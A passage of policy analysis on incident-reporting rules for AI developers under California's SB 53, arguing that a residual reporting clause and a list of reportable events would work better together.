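As with any standard, developers can interpret a residual clause in their own favour, and courts can apply it with hindsight. However, reporting is a small burden compared with delaying a release or rebuilding a data centre, so a developer that is unsure can file a report. The clause could also protect developers from penalties if they recorded a reasonable explanation for not reporting, and the Office could publish anonymised examples of the reports it wants.

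The two repairs work better together. A list would settle familiar cases with little effort, and a residual clause would require developers to report unfamiliar ones even if no one had been injured. If the legislature gave it the power, the Office could then add each new kind of event to the list after seeing a few examples. SB 53 currently lets the Office adopt regulations to recognise equivalent federal reporting rules, but not to extend California's own definition.
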